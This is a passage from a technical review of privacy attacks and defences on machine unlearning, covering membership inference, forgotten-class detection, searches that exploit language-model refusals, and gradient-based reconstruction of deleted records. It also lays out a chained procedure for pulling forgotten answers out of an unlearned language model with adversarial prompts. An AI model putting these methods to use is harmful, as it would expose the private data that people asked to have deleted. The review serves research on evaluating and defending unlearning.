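An earlier test, U-LiRA, uses retrained models in the denominator instead of $Q_h(z)$. Naderloui and colleagues object that unlearning also changes a model's outputs on records it never trained on. If unlearning has damaged the model, its outputs on all records may differ from a retrained model's, which doesn't help the attacker identify the forgotten ones. They compare the model with retrained ones in a separate test, which measures how well the unlearning imitates retraining.

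The two tests can give very different results. With ℓ1-sparse unlearning on CIFAR-10, the attacker identified 1.4% of vulnerable forgotten records at a false-positive rate of 1%, barely better than guessing. In the comparison with retraining, the corresponding rate was 23.3%. The method was therefore a poor imitation of retraining, but this attacker still learned almost nothing about which records had been forgotten.

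### Which records RULI can identify

Some records are much easier to identify than others. Naderloui and colleagues first ran a membership attack on ordinary trained models and chose 600 "vulnerable" records that it detected easily and 600 "protected" ones that it didn't. They then compared forget sets containing different mixtures of the two groups. The table gives RULI's true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 1%, where guessing would also give 1%. GA+ is gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning on the retain set. NegGrad+ combines both steps in one objective.

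| Unlearning method | Random records | Random records from one class | Vulnerable records only | Vulnerable records, unlearned with protected ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 1% | 5% | 8.53% |
| GA+ | 7% | 3% | 6% | 22.75% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 4% | 21% | 18.48% |

Testing GA+ on random records would give a true-positive rate of 7%, but the rate is about 23% for the vulnerable people in a mixed forget set. Naderloui and colleagues suspect the gap arises because these methods update the model using the average over a batch of forgotten records. When most of the batch is easy to forget, the average may not change the model enough to hide the rest. Real deletion requests probably come as a mixture, so the last column is more realistic than it may look.

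These percentages are based on few records. RULI's standard setup leaves 200 of 600 target records out of training, so a false-positive rate of 1% means two false positives. One more or fewer could noticeably change the true-positive rate. A second experiment, averaged over ten runs, is more reliable and separates the effect of choosing vulnerable records from that of the new test. For SCRUB, the older U-LiRA test identified 1.13% of random records from one class and 8.6% of vulnerable ones, while RULI identified 1.7% and 11.8%. Most of the increase from 1.13% to 11.8% therefore came from the choice of records.

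Tests can also understate the risk by pooling all the records. An average-case attack fits a single rule to all the confidence scores, like the 90% threshold in the cat example. On a vision transformer that had unlearned vulnerable Tiny-ImageNet pictures using SCRUB, the average-case attack identified 1.0% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. RULI, which tests each record individually, identified 10.9% of the same kind of target. On random pictures the rates were 1.0% and 6.0%, so individual testing made a large difference here even when the targets weren't chosen for being vulnerable.

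An attacker can use her shadow models to find the vulnerable records, which are the candidates that leave a strong trace. She can then claim membership only for people whose records she has a good chance of judging correctly.

RULI also works on small language models. Naderloui and colleagues fine-tuned two of them, made them forget sequences of seven tokens (words or parts of words), and detected up to 54% of the sequences at a false-positive rate of 1%. They consider the method hard to apply to production language models, because it needs many shadow models and because a production model's broad knowledge makes membership harder to measure.

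### Fine-tuning the model to bring out the traces

An attacker who has the unlearned model's weights can fine-tune the model as well as query it. *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (Yaxin Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents the Reminiscence Attack, in which the attacker fine-tunes the model and observes how it responds. The attacker doesn't need the original model.

To test whether a model has unlearned a whole class, the attacker fine-tunes it on samples of that class and counts the steps $n$ until it classifies 75% of them correctly. The class's score is $1-n/N$, where $N$ is the maximum number of steps allowed. A class that the model learns unusually fast was probably in its original training data. The attacker averages the scores over several learning rates because a single rate can be misleading.

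The attacker compares the forgotten class with other classes that the same model has never seen, so few-shot learning alone can't explain a high score. On CIFAR-20, which groups the images of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad classes, the attack was right 95.52% of the time against random labelling and 95.27% against SalUn. The better of two earlier attacks was right 61.40% and 67.40% of the time. As expected, the attack did no better than guessing against a retrained model.

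The true-positive rates for CIFAR-20 classes are all multiples of 6.25%, which suggests that they rest on only 16 forgotten classes. But the gap between 95% and 50% is too large for this to change the conclusion.

Individual records need a different procedure, since the attacker doesn't know which candidates belong together. She fine-tunes the model on retained data at a low learning rate, then runs a likelihood-ratio test on each candidate. Yaxin Xiao and colleagues reason that many unlearned models only appear to have settled into a new state. Further training on retained data moves them back towards the old state and raises their accuracy more on forgotten records than on new ones. An attacker without retained data can instead fine-tune on the candidates she confidently identifies as members in a first test.

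The gains were smaller here. On CIFAR-20 with gradient ascent, fine-tuning raised the attack's accuracy from 61.80% to 72.90%, compared with 51.35% against the retrained model. The attack's accuracy reached only 53.20% against RUM, one of the more resistant methods. The attack requires access to the model's weights. Without that access, the version for individual records becomes an ordinary likelihood-ratio test, although an attacker looking for forgotten classes could first try to build a copy of the model from its outputs.

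Yaxin Xiao and colleagues also propose a defence with two phases. The first changes the model's internal features for forgotten records until they are orthogonal to the original ones. The second fine-tunes the model on the retain set, so that an attacker who does the same can reveal little more about the forgotten records. The defence reduced their attack's accuracy to at most 53.80% in all the classification experiments, and took 2% to 12% of the time needed for retraining. It needs the retain set, which not every provider has kept.

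### Forgotten, retained or never seen

Both RULI and the Reminiscence Attack distinguish forgotten records from ones the model never trained on. But most of the patients on the former employee's list probably never asked for a deletion, so their records are still in the retain set. A low false-positive rate on records the model never trained on doesn't guarantee a low rate on retained records.

Unlearning can make this problem worse by reducing the model's accuracy on the records that remain. In Naderloui and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a retrained model correctly classified 96.19% of the vulnerable records in the retain set, while the unlearned models averaged about 65%. A patient who never requested deletion could therefore look like someone whose record the hospital had deleted.

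TC-UMIA, the three-way attack from *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, can separate the patients who stayed from those who left if the attacker has outputs from the models before and after unlearning. She could also run an ordinary membership test on each model and infer that a record was forgotten if it tests as a member only before the update. But separate tests can indicate that a record joined the training set during a deletion, which is impossible. They also ignore how much the model's confidence changed, which TC-UMIA takes into account.

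The table shows the share of records that each attack put in the right group after retraining. The three groups were equally large, so guessing would get 33%.

| Dataset (ResNet-18) | TC-UMIA | Chen and colleagues' attack, adapted to three groups | Two separate membership tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 92.50% | 86.42% | 83.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.98% | 62.11% | 56.98% |
| CINIC-10 | 59.26% | 51.06% | 44.19% |

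TC-UMIA also works better when models overfit. On CIFAR-10, it scored 53.38% when both the original and unlearned models overfitted heavily, and 37.51% when neither did. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments with neural networks.

Tests with equal groups also overstate the attack's accuracy. In practice the forgotten group is much smaller than the other two, and TC-UMIA became noticeably less accurate when the experimenters shrank that group. Even then, they had one forgotten record for every six others, a far higher proportion than a real candidate list is likely to contain.

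### How many accusations would be right?

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidates, of whom 10 are in the forget set. Her attack has a true-positive rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1%, roughly what RULI achieved against GA+ on vulnerable records. She can expect to identify 2 of the 10 forgotten people and wrongly accuse about 10 of the other 990. Only about one in six of her accusations is right, and she misses 8 of the forgotten people.

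The ratio of right to wrong accusations is

$$\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}=\frac{\text{forgotten candidates}}{\text{other candidates}}\times\frac{\text{true-positive rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

The attack supplies the second factor, which is 20 here. The first depends on how good her original list was. Suppose she can rule out some of the others without losing any of the 10.

| Candidates | Forgotten among them | Right accusations | Wrong accusations | Share that are right |
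|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 9.9 | 17% |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 0.9 | 69% |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 95% |

Cutting the list to 100 helps her as much as reducing the attack's false-positive rate from 1% to 0.09%, and it may be much easier. To shorten it, she might learn that all the requests came from one clinic, or look for patients who had complained publicly about the hospital. A leaked deletion notice with the names removed could still give her dates or postcodes. Because the same attack can range from nearly useless to dangerous depending on the list, a threat model should specify how the attacker got the list and what share of it is likely to be forgotten.

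The example also shows why a result at a higher false-positive rate may be of little use. In the CIFAR-20 experiment with gradient ascent, the Reminiscence Attack identified 44% of forgotten records at a false-positive rate of 10%. At those rates, an attacker would make about 4 right accusations and 99 wrong ones with the list of 1,000, compared with 4 right and 1 wrong with the list of 20.

But some attackers don't mind being wrong. A blackmailer could send the same threat to all 12 people the first attack flagged, and the 10 he wrongly accused would be harmed too.

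### Proving a deletion without revealing it

A measurable change in how the model responds to someone's data could serve as evidence that the data was deleted, but attackers using membership inference look for the same kind of change.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose giving the evidence to the provider and hiding it from everyone else. The provider has both models and measures how much less likely an answer $y$ to a question $x$ has become:

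$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log p_o(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_u(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $p_o$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities from the original and unlearned models, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. If the original gives every token a probability of 50% and the unlearned model gives each 0.5%, the gap is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. Unlearning counts as auditable if this gap is clearly larger for the forget set than for the retain set.

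Tiwary and colleagues scored eleven unlearning methods on TOFU for auditability, resistance to membership inference, forgetting and retained knowledge. None passed all four. RMU passed on auditability but was vulnerable to membership inference, while CEU resisted membership inference but failed on auditability. Three methods (NPO, PDU and UNDIAL) passed on everything except retained knowledge. A provider can therefore make unlearning auditable and still resist membership inference, but these three methods damaged the rest of the model in doing so.

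The proposal has two stages. The first, GapWiden, trains the unlearned model further until the gap for forgotten answers reaches a chosen size, while keeping the gap for retained answers close to zero. In the second, GapVeil, the original model drafts each answer and the system calculates the draft's gap. If the gap is too large, the system rejects the draft and asks the original model for another without the words that caused the problem. The unlearned model is used only to check drafts, so users never see an answer from it.

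On TOFU and a second benchmark, MUSE, all eleven methods then matched a retrained model on auditability and resistance to membership inference. Retained knowledge improved for nine of them but stayed below the retrained model's level.

A serious drawback of GapVeil is that the provider keeps using the original model. The model's parameters still contain whatever they memorised, so GapVeil only filters the output. Keeping the original model also undermines the argument that attackers won't find it because companies overwrite it.

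A large gap shows that the unlearned model is less likely to give the forgotten answer, but a model could learn to avoid an answer while still storing it. GapWiden trains directly for a large gap, so the provider can produce this evidence without removing any more information. The person who asked for the deletion also has to trust the provider's measurement, because only the provider has both models.

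An attacker might be able to detect GapVeil by timing its answers. The system usually accepts its first draft for a question about retained data but may need several drafts for one about forgotten data. Unless the provider hides the delay, the attacker could learn which questions triggered the filter.

### Moving the weights without changing the answers

*WARP* protects against an attacker who compares a model's weights before and after unlearning. Approximate unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly, and the change is close to the gradient of the error on the forgotten records. The attacker can therefore subtract one set of weights from the other and check whether a candidate record's gradient matches the difference. Records with large gradients are the easiest to detect.

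WARP exploits the fact that different weights can produce the same answers. Suppose a neuron passes on positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, as many do. Doubling all the weights leading into it and halving those leading out gives a network with different numbers and identical behaviour. WARP looks for a change $g$ of this sort that minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f(x;g\cdot\theta),y)\big\|^2-\beta\,\|g\cdot\theta-\theta\|^2$$

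while barely increasing the error on the retain set. The first term shrinks the gradients of the forgotten records. The second rewards moving the weights $\theta$ away from their original values, and $\beta$ sets the balance. The developer makes these moves before or during unlearning, so WARP can be added to existing gradient-based methods.

Across six unlearning methods, WARP reduced the attacker's advantage, measured by AUC, by up to 64% for attackers with query access and up to 92% for attackers with access to the weights. If the advantage is the amount by which the AUC exceeds 0.5, these best cases would lower an AUC of 0.75 to 0.59 with query access and 0.52 with the weights. Accuracy on the retain set stayed about the same.

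WARP helps even against attackers who see only the model's answers. Its main version preserves answers only on the retain set, so answers about forgotten records can change. Its moves also give the unlearning method a different starting point. WARP helps more against attackers with access to the weights, which makes sense because they rely on the difference it is designed to disguise.

An attacker who knows that the developer used WARP might try to reverse part of it by rescaling the neurons in both models to a common standard before subtracting the weights. This would undo simple doubling and halving, but not the more complicated changes. WARP is a defence for approximate unlearning, so it doesn't help a provider that retrains from scratch, as in Chen and colleagues' main experiments, where the two models' answers were enough to expose the deleted record.

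## Recovering forgotten data without any candidates

The former hospital employee had a list of patients to test. An attacker with no list and no forgotten records has to use the model itself to work out what it forgot. He might learn only which class or subject the provider removed. With more access, he may recover the questions the model no longer answers, or the deleted record itself.

### Finding the forgotten class

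When a face-recognition model has one class per customer, finding the forgotten class can identify a person. Zheng and colleagues study three attackers who try to do this using only the unlearned model.

The first attacker has the model's weights and a few samples from the same distribution as the training data. He keeps the model's feature extractor, trains new last layers on small sets of images, and compares each new layer with the model's own last layer. A new layer trained on a retained class should resemble the model's own layer more closely than one trained on a forgotten class.

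The other two attackers have no data, so they make their own pictures. The attacker with access to the weights starts from random noise and uses gradients to change it until the model is as confident as possible that it belongs to a given class. The attacker with query access uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the random pictures that score highest for the class, combines them, makes small changes and repeats. The pictures made with gradients still look like noise to a person, but the model is usually confident about those for retained classes and much less confident about those for forgotten ones. The attacker therefore flags a class as forgotten if the model's confidence is well below the average.

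The table gives the share of classes that each attack judged correctly, averaged over four ten-class datasets and five unlearning methods. The last row gives the score for always answering that the model has forgotten nothing.

| Attacker | One class forgotten | Three classes forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and a few samples (decision tree) | 91.56% | 96.12% |
| Weights, no data (confidence threshold) | 98.45% | 91.22% |
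| Queries, no data (confidence threshold) | 77.75% | 75.89% |
| Always "nothing forgotten" | 90% | 70% |

Zheng and colleagues compare their results with 50%, the score from tossing a coin for each class. This makes the attack with query access look better than it is, because naming one class at random scores 82% on average when the model has forgotten one class. The score also doesn't show whether the attack found the forgotten class, which is what an attacker most wants to know. An attack that always flagged the right class along with two wrong ones would score 80%, the same as an attack that always named a single wrong class. The share of runs in which the attack named exactly the right classes would be more informative.

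The attack that uses the model's weights but no data gives a much stronger result. When the model was retrained without one class, this attack still judged 99.75% of classes correctly, so exact unlearning doesn't prevent it. The retrained model still has an output for the missing class but has learned not to use it. Removing that output would stop this attack, but anyone who had seen the old list of classes could then tell which one was gone.

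The attack with samples uses a decision tree that learns from examples labelled as retained or forgotten, so the attacker would need a source of labels, perhaps shadow models. A version that groups the scores without labels averaged 85.22% for one forgotten class. Comparing last layers kept working as the number of forgotten classes grew, but on house numbers the gradient attack became much less accurate when the model had forgotten more than four of the ten classes.

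The task is easier for an attacker who can query both the original model and the unlearned one. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hongsheng Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who prepares ten artificial pictures per class that the original model assigns to that class with at least 99.9% confidence. After the unlearning, the user submits them again and picks the class whose confidence has fallen most as the forgotten one. The researchers tested this on a model fine-tuned on 512 pictures, about 50 per class, and repeated the test with each of the ten classes as the forgotten one.

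| Share of the class deleted | Classes named correctly, approximate unlearning | Classes named correctly, retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Half | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| A tenth (about five pictures) | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Random guessing would be right one time in ten, so even the weakest result is above chance, although ten trials are too few to be sure. The user needs no data but must prepare the pictures before the provider replaces the original model.

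### Finding the forgotten questions

A language model has no fixed list of classes to check, but if unlearning taught it to refuse certain questions, an attacker can look for the refusals. Au and colleagues give the example of a clinical assistant that has unlearned a patient's HIV treatment. If it answers other questions about the patient but refuses one about HIV treatment, the attacker can infer the connection between the patient and the treatment, even though the model never reveals the answer.

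Targeted Active Search starts from the retained prompts. The attacker extracts every name from them and turns the questions into templates, such as "Where was [name] born?" The attacker then fills templates with names, asks the model the resulting questions, and checks whether each reply contains a phrase such as "I don't know" or means something similar.

Asking every question about every name would take too long, so the attacker keeps a score for each name. The score is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both start at 1. In the simplest case, a refusal adds 4 to $\alpha$ and an ordinary answer adds 1 to $\beta$. Refusals count for more because the model rarely refuses questions about retained subjects. After two refusals and one answer, a name's score is $9/11$, or 0.82. After three answers and no refusals, it is 0.20. Templates have scores too, and a template that produces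 refusals for everybody counts for less.

The search has three phases. The attacker first spreads up to 20% of his queries across many names. He then concentrates on the promising ones, but chooses partly at random so that he sometimes returns to names he has rarely tried. He uses the last 10% to ask the model the same questions about each leading candidate, the same number of times, so that he can compare their refusal rates. After the search, he puts the winning name into every template and keeps the questions that the model refuses.

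Au and colleagues tested this on TOFU and two other benchmarks. In DUSK, the forget set and the retain set share some knowledge, and PISTOL contains questions about relations between pairs of invented companies. They used three language models and three unlearning methods. DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the forgotten answer, NPO only makes that answer less likely, and LUNAR makes the model's internal activity on forgotten questions resemble its activity on questions it really can't answer.

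| Benchmark | Forgotten name or pair identified | Forgotten prompts reconstructed | Reconstructed prompts that were correct | Queries used, stopping early | Queries for exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 100% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 285 | 1,278 |
| PISTOL | 100% | 95.4% | 65.8% | 868 | 18,216 |
| TOFU | 100% | 87.3% | 57.6% | 2,488 | 804,138 |

On PISTOL, the search was more accurate than asking every question, which identified the right pair in only 89% of runs. Unlearning one relation made the models refuse questions about related pairs too, and the final phase of the search helps separate those pairs from the real target.

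This attack can work even on models that score low on answer leakage. After unlearning with NPO on PISTOL, the models' replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, yet the search reconstructed 96.1% of the forgotten prompts. A developer who tests only whether the model still gives the answers would miss this vulnerability.

A question counted as reconstructed if another language model judged that it had the same person and general topic as a forgotten one. This standard is loose enough that a question about someone's date of birth could match one about whether their birth is documented. The attacker therefore learns what the forgotten questions were about, but not necessarily their wording or the exact fact they asked for.

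The TOFU row also contains the most impressive saving, 99.7% fewer queries than exhaustive search. The exhaustive figure multiplies 223 names by all 3,606 templates in the data, many of which are paraphrases of each other. Before searching, the attacker had condensed these to 74 templates and kept 30 that ask for short factual answers. Trying all 223 names in those 30 templates would take 6,690 queries, so the search itself saved about 63%. Most of the rest came from merging paraphrases. (The adaptive search can cope without this step. With the original templates and a budget of 5,000 queries, it still always found the name on two of the three language models, but only half the time on the third.)

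### What the search takes for granted

The attacker starts without a candidate list but can build one from the retained prompts. In the TOFU experiment, this list has 223 names and always includes the forgotten author. A hospital might have 100,000 patients, and asking even one question about each would take 20 times the budget that Au and colleagues allowed for TOFU. An attacker without the prompts could take names from public sources, but he would need some luck to include the right person.

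The forgotten person also has to appear in the retained data. This is plausible when a developer removes one private fact about a public figure. It is less likely when someone like Ana asks a company to erase everything it has about her, unless other people's records mention her.

The attack relies on refusals, so JensUn, which trains a model to say "No idea", looks like an easy target. Forgetting would be harder to detect in a model that gives plausible wrong answers, but those answers would mislead honest users. Au and colleagues expect that varying the wording of refusals wouldn't be enough, since the search also uses meaning and combines evidence from many replies. They suggest making replies to forgotten and ordinary questions indistinguishable, but leave open how to do it.

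A model retrained without the forgotten data would be a useful control, because it might also decline to answer questions about the missing facts while answering others about the same person. If the search works equally well on that model, the refusals reveal a gap in what the model learned and aren't a fault of the unlearning method.

The benchmarks suit the attack because their questions follow few patterns. DUSK has 18 templates and PISTOL has 34, whereas a collection of private emails may have no reusable questions. The main experiments also used the same forgotten name or pair in all 27 runs on each benchmark, so the 100% rates are little evidence of how much the difficulty varies between people.

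Further tests with two forgotten people covered four pairs. The search ranked both people above everyone else in all 36 runs, but gave the wrong number of forgotten people in 10 of them. The attacker can stop early only if they know there is a single target.

### Using the difference between two models as a gradient

An attacker with the weights of both the original and the unlearned model may be able to reconstruct the deleted record itself. Suppose the provider unlearns a record $(x,y)$ with one step of gradient ascent:

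$$\theta_u=\theta_o+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Subtracting the original weights from the unlearned ones gives the gradient of the model's error on that record, multiplied by $\eta$.

A gradient can reveal a record because it depends on the record's values. For a model that predicts a number as $w^\top x$, the gradient of the squared error is $2(w^\top x-y)\,x$, which is the record multiplied by a single number. Suppose each record contains an age, a salary in thousands and a constant 1, and the weights change by $(-8,-6,-0.2)$. Dividing by the last value gives $(40,30,1)$, so the deleted person was 40 and earned 30,000.

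Retraining might seem to prevent this, since the provider never takes a gradient step on the deleted record. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, show that it doesn't for linear regression. When the provider removes one record and retrains, the remaining records pull the weights to a new optimum, and the change mixes the deleted record's values with correlations in the rest of the data. Let $\beta^+$ and $\beta^-$ be the weights before and after the deletion. Then

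$$C(\beta^+-\beta^-)=\alpha x$$

where $\alpha$ is a single number and $C=X^\top X+\lambda I$ describes those correlations. ($X$ contains the full training data, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights.) Multiplying by $C$ undoes the mixing, and the constant 1 again gives the scale. The attacker doesn't have the training data, but he can estimate $C$ from public data with the same distribution. His data access is therefore grey-box, although he has no candidate for the deleted record.

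The approach extends to other models by replacing $C$ with the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Bertran and colleagues tested it on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, and on CIFAR-10, using simple classifiers retrained after each deletion. Their reconstructions were closer to the deleted pictures than were the average public picture or the public picture whose prediction had changed most. The advantage was clearest on CIFAR-10.

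Ordinary membership inference did little better than guessing on one of Bertran and colleagues' linear models, as it did on the decision tree in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy as additional protection.

### Reconstructing pictures and text

In a deep network, the attacker can't usually get the record by division, so he searches for an input that would produce the same gradient. Hongsheng Hu and colleagues call this an unlearning inversion attack. Their attacker runs the server that hosts a company's models, so he has both sets of weights, but he has no training data and doesn't know the unlearning method. He starts with an arbitrary picture $x'$ and changes its pixels to minimise

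$$-\cos\big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x'),\,g\big)+\lambda\,\text{TV}(x')$$

where $g$ is the gradient estimated from the difference in weights. The first term rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as $g$, and the second penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because real photographs are mostly smooth.

When a provider removed one picture with a single gradient step, the attack usually recovered enough to recognise the object. This is the easiest case, because the difference in weights is almost exactly the gradient the attacker wants. When the provider retrained the model instead, the recovered pictures were unrecognisable in the main experiment. Some were recognisable when the model was fine-tuned on only eight pictures. That is a very small training set, but the result shows that retraining doesn't rule out the attack.

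*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to text. Words are harder to recover than pixels because an attacker can't change one word gradually into another. The paper's textual unlearning leakage attack therefore searches over embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, and converts the result back into words. It keeps the embeddings within the range of those for real words. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the length of the text and the unlearning algorithm, and uses the algorithm to calculate how unlearning each guess would change the weights.

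The researchers fine-tuned two language models on 1,000 short comments to predict the writer's age group or income, then unlearned one comment. The table shows the range across two datasets and four approximate unlearning methods.

| Model | Original words recovered | Original two-word sequences recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4b | 66–82% | 32–67% |
| OPT-1.3b | 15–47% | 2–22% |

Someone with 80% of the words and two thirds of the word pairs could probably understand a short comment. The OPT results are much weaker. Du and colleagues report that the attack recovered 40% of the words on average, but their eight results average about 33%. Some of those words would be common ones like "the", which any guess might include. Reconstructing the text from the weight difference for a different deletion would show how much overlap arises by chance.

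In federated learning, participants train on their own devices and share gradients with a server, so an attacker may get gradients without subtracting weights. *DRAGD* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients from before and after unlearning. The attacker first reconstructs the remaining data from the later gradient, then holds that data fixed and searches for the additional records that would account for the earlier one.

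Model outputs alone can sometimes contain enough information to recover forgotten data. *Machine Unlearning: A Comprehensive Survey* (Weiqi Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier attacks by Gao and colleagues that try to reconstruct a deleted record or its label from the outputs of the models before and after deletion, without any samples.

### Why large models and batched deletions make reconstruction harder

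If a provider deletes several records together, the attacker gets only their combined effect. In linear regression, multiplying the change in weights by $C$ gives a weighted sum of the deleted records. If the records belong to two people aged 40 and 60, the attacker gets a blend that may match neither of them, and can't separate the two records from this sum alone.

A neural network has many more weights, so its weight difference contains more information for separating the records. When Hongsheng Hu and colleagues unlearned 128 pictures at once, they still obtained five readable reconstructions, including one with a recognisable cat's eye. But they selected those five, and they acknowledge that recovering every picture may be impossible. Unlearning pictures in a batch probably makes a particular person's photograph harder to recover, but a provider can't assume that it protects everyone.

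The amount of training between the two models matters too. Many unlearning methods take several steps and also train on retained data to repair the model. *WARP* writes the resulting change, for one forgotten record, as approximately

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\eta\,(g_r-a\,g_f)$$

where $g_r$ and $g_f$ are the gradients for retained and forgotten data, and $a$ is the weight given to forgetting. The retained data obscures the forgotten record, and simply inverting $\Delta\theta$ worked badly in WARP's experiments.

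A stronger attack uses a small set of images distributed like the training data to find the main directions of the gradient in the original and unlearned models. Training on retained data should produce similar directions in both models, while the forgotten record should mainly affect those in the original. The attacker therefore keeps only the directions that are active in the original model but not in the unlearned one. This improved reconstruction across models and datasets. WARP's defence is meant to obstruct both this attack and membership inference.

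This makes one of Hongsheng Hu and colleagues' defences harder to judge. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on 100 additional pictures before release. At a learning rate of 0.005, this blurred the reconstructions past the point where they considered the attack defeated, and the model's accuracy was 6% higher than without the defence. That result doesn't fit their conclusion that all three of their defences heavily damage the model, although the other two, adding noise and pruning weights, did reduce accuracy. However, fine-tuning hides the gradient in much the same way as training on retained data, so an attacker with similar pictures might be able to filter out its effect.

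Other defences for gradients mix several records together. *UnlearnShield* (2026) points out that this doesn't suit a request to delete a single picture.

The calculations also take a lot of compute for large models. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so for a model with 1.4 billion weights it would have about two billion billion entries. An attacker can avoid storing it by calculating only its product with a given vector, but that still takes a lot of compute. Longer texts also have more unknown words to recover. Du and colleagues' success with one short comment out of 1,000 is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could recover a long document removed from a leading chatbot, especially if the developer deleted thousands of documents in the same update.

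### Turning a found topic into a recovered answer

Many attacks need a forgotten sample or at least the right question, so an attacker without one might try to infer it first. An attacker with the weights of both the original and unlearned models has little reason to do this, because he can run the original, which still recognises the deleted face or answers the forgotten question. He would reconstruct the data mainly to learn what the provider deleted. Inference is more useful to an attacker who has only the unlearned model.

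Suppose an attacker has query access to a language model that has forgotten one person's private details. The attacker could use Targeted Active Search to find the person and the topics, write specific questions about them, and then use the adversarial prompts that Gupta and colleagues tested to get the answers. The illustrative calculation below uses three rates from experiments on TOFU and two assumed rates.

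| Step | Success rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The forgotten person is among the attacker's names | 50% | Assumption |
| The search identifies the person | 100% | Au and colleagues |
| It finds the topic of a given forgotten question | 87.3% | Au and colleagues |
| The attacker turns the topic into the right question | 60% | Assumption |
| An adversarial prompt gets the answer | 72.8% | Lowest rate in Gupta and colleagues' tests |

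Each rate applies only if the earlier steps succeed, so the chance of recovering a given answer is

$$0.5\times1\times0.873\times0.6\times0.728\approx0.19$$

The attacker would recover about one forgotten answer in five. If he were certain to have the person's name, as in the benchmark, he would recover 38%. Using only the three measured rates would give 64%, but that leaves out the two steps that are likely to be hardest outside a benchmark.

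Even 19% may be too high. Gupta and colleagues counted some partial answers as successes, and they used different models and unlearning methods from Au and colleagues. A model that refuses firmly is easy for the search to detect but may be harder to persuade, in which case the two rates shouldn't be combined this way. The attacker also wastes effort on false leads, since 42% of the reconstructed TOFU prompts weren't about forgotten topics. He can't easily tell a recovered answer from an invented one.

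Au and colleagues tested the second and third steps in the same runs. They measured how much the models revealed when asked the forgotten questions directly, but didn't use the reconstructed prompts to extract answers. Gupta and colleagues started with questions they already knew. So none of these experiments tested the whole sequence. A proper test would run it on one unlearned model and, for comparison, on a retrained model.

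Research on image classifiers has a similar gap. An attacker could find the forgotten class, look up the name of the person it represents, collect five photographs of that person and use Ha and colleagues' prototype attack to make the model recognise them again. Zheng and colleagues tested only the first step, and Ha and colleagues tested only the last.

*Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships* (2025) assumes the attacker already has forgotten pictures but not their labels. The attacker uses the unlearned model to label them along with other pictures, then trains a second model on those labels, giving the most weight to pictures that both models confidently label the same way. This can recover the right labels without the original model. The attack could help someone who already has unlabeled photographs, but it doesn't recover the photographs themselves.
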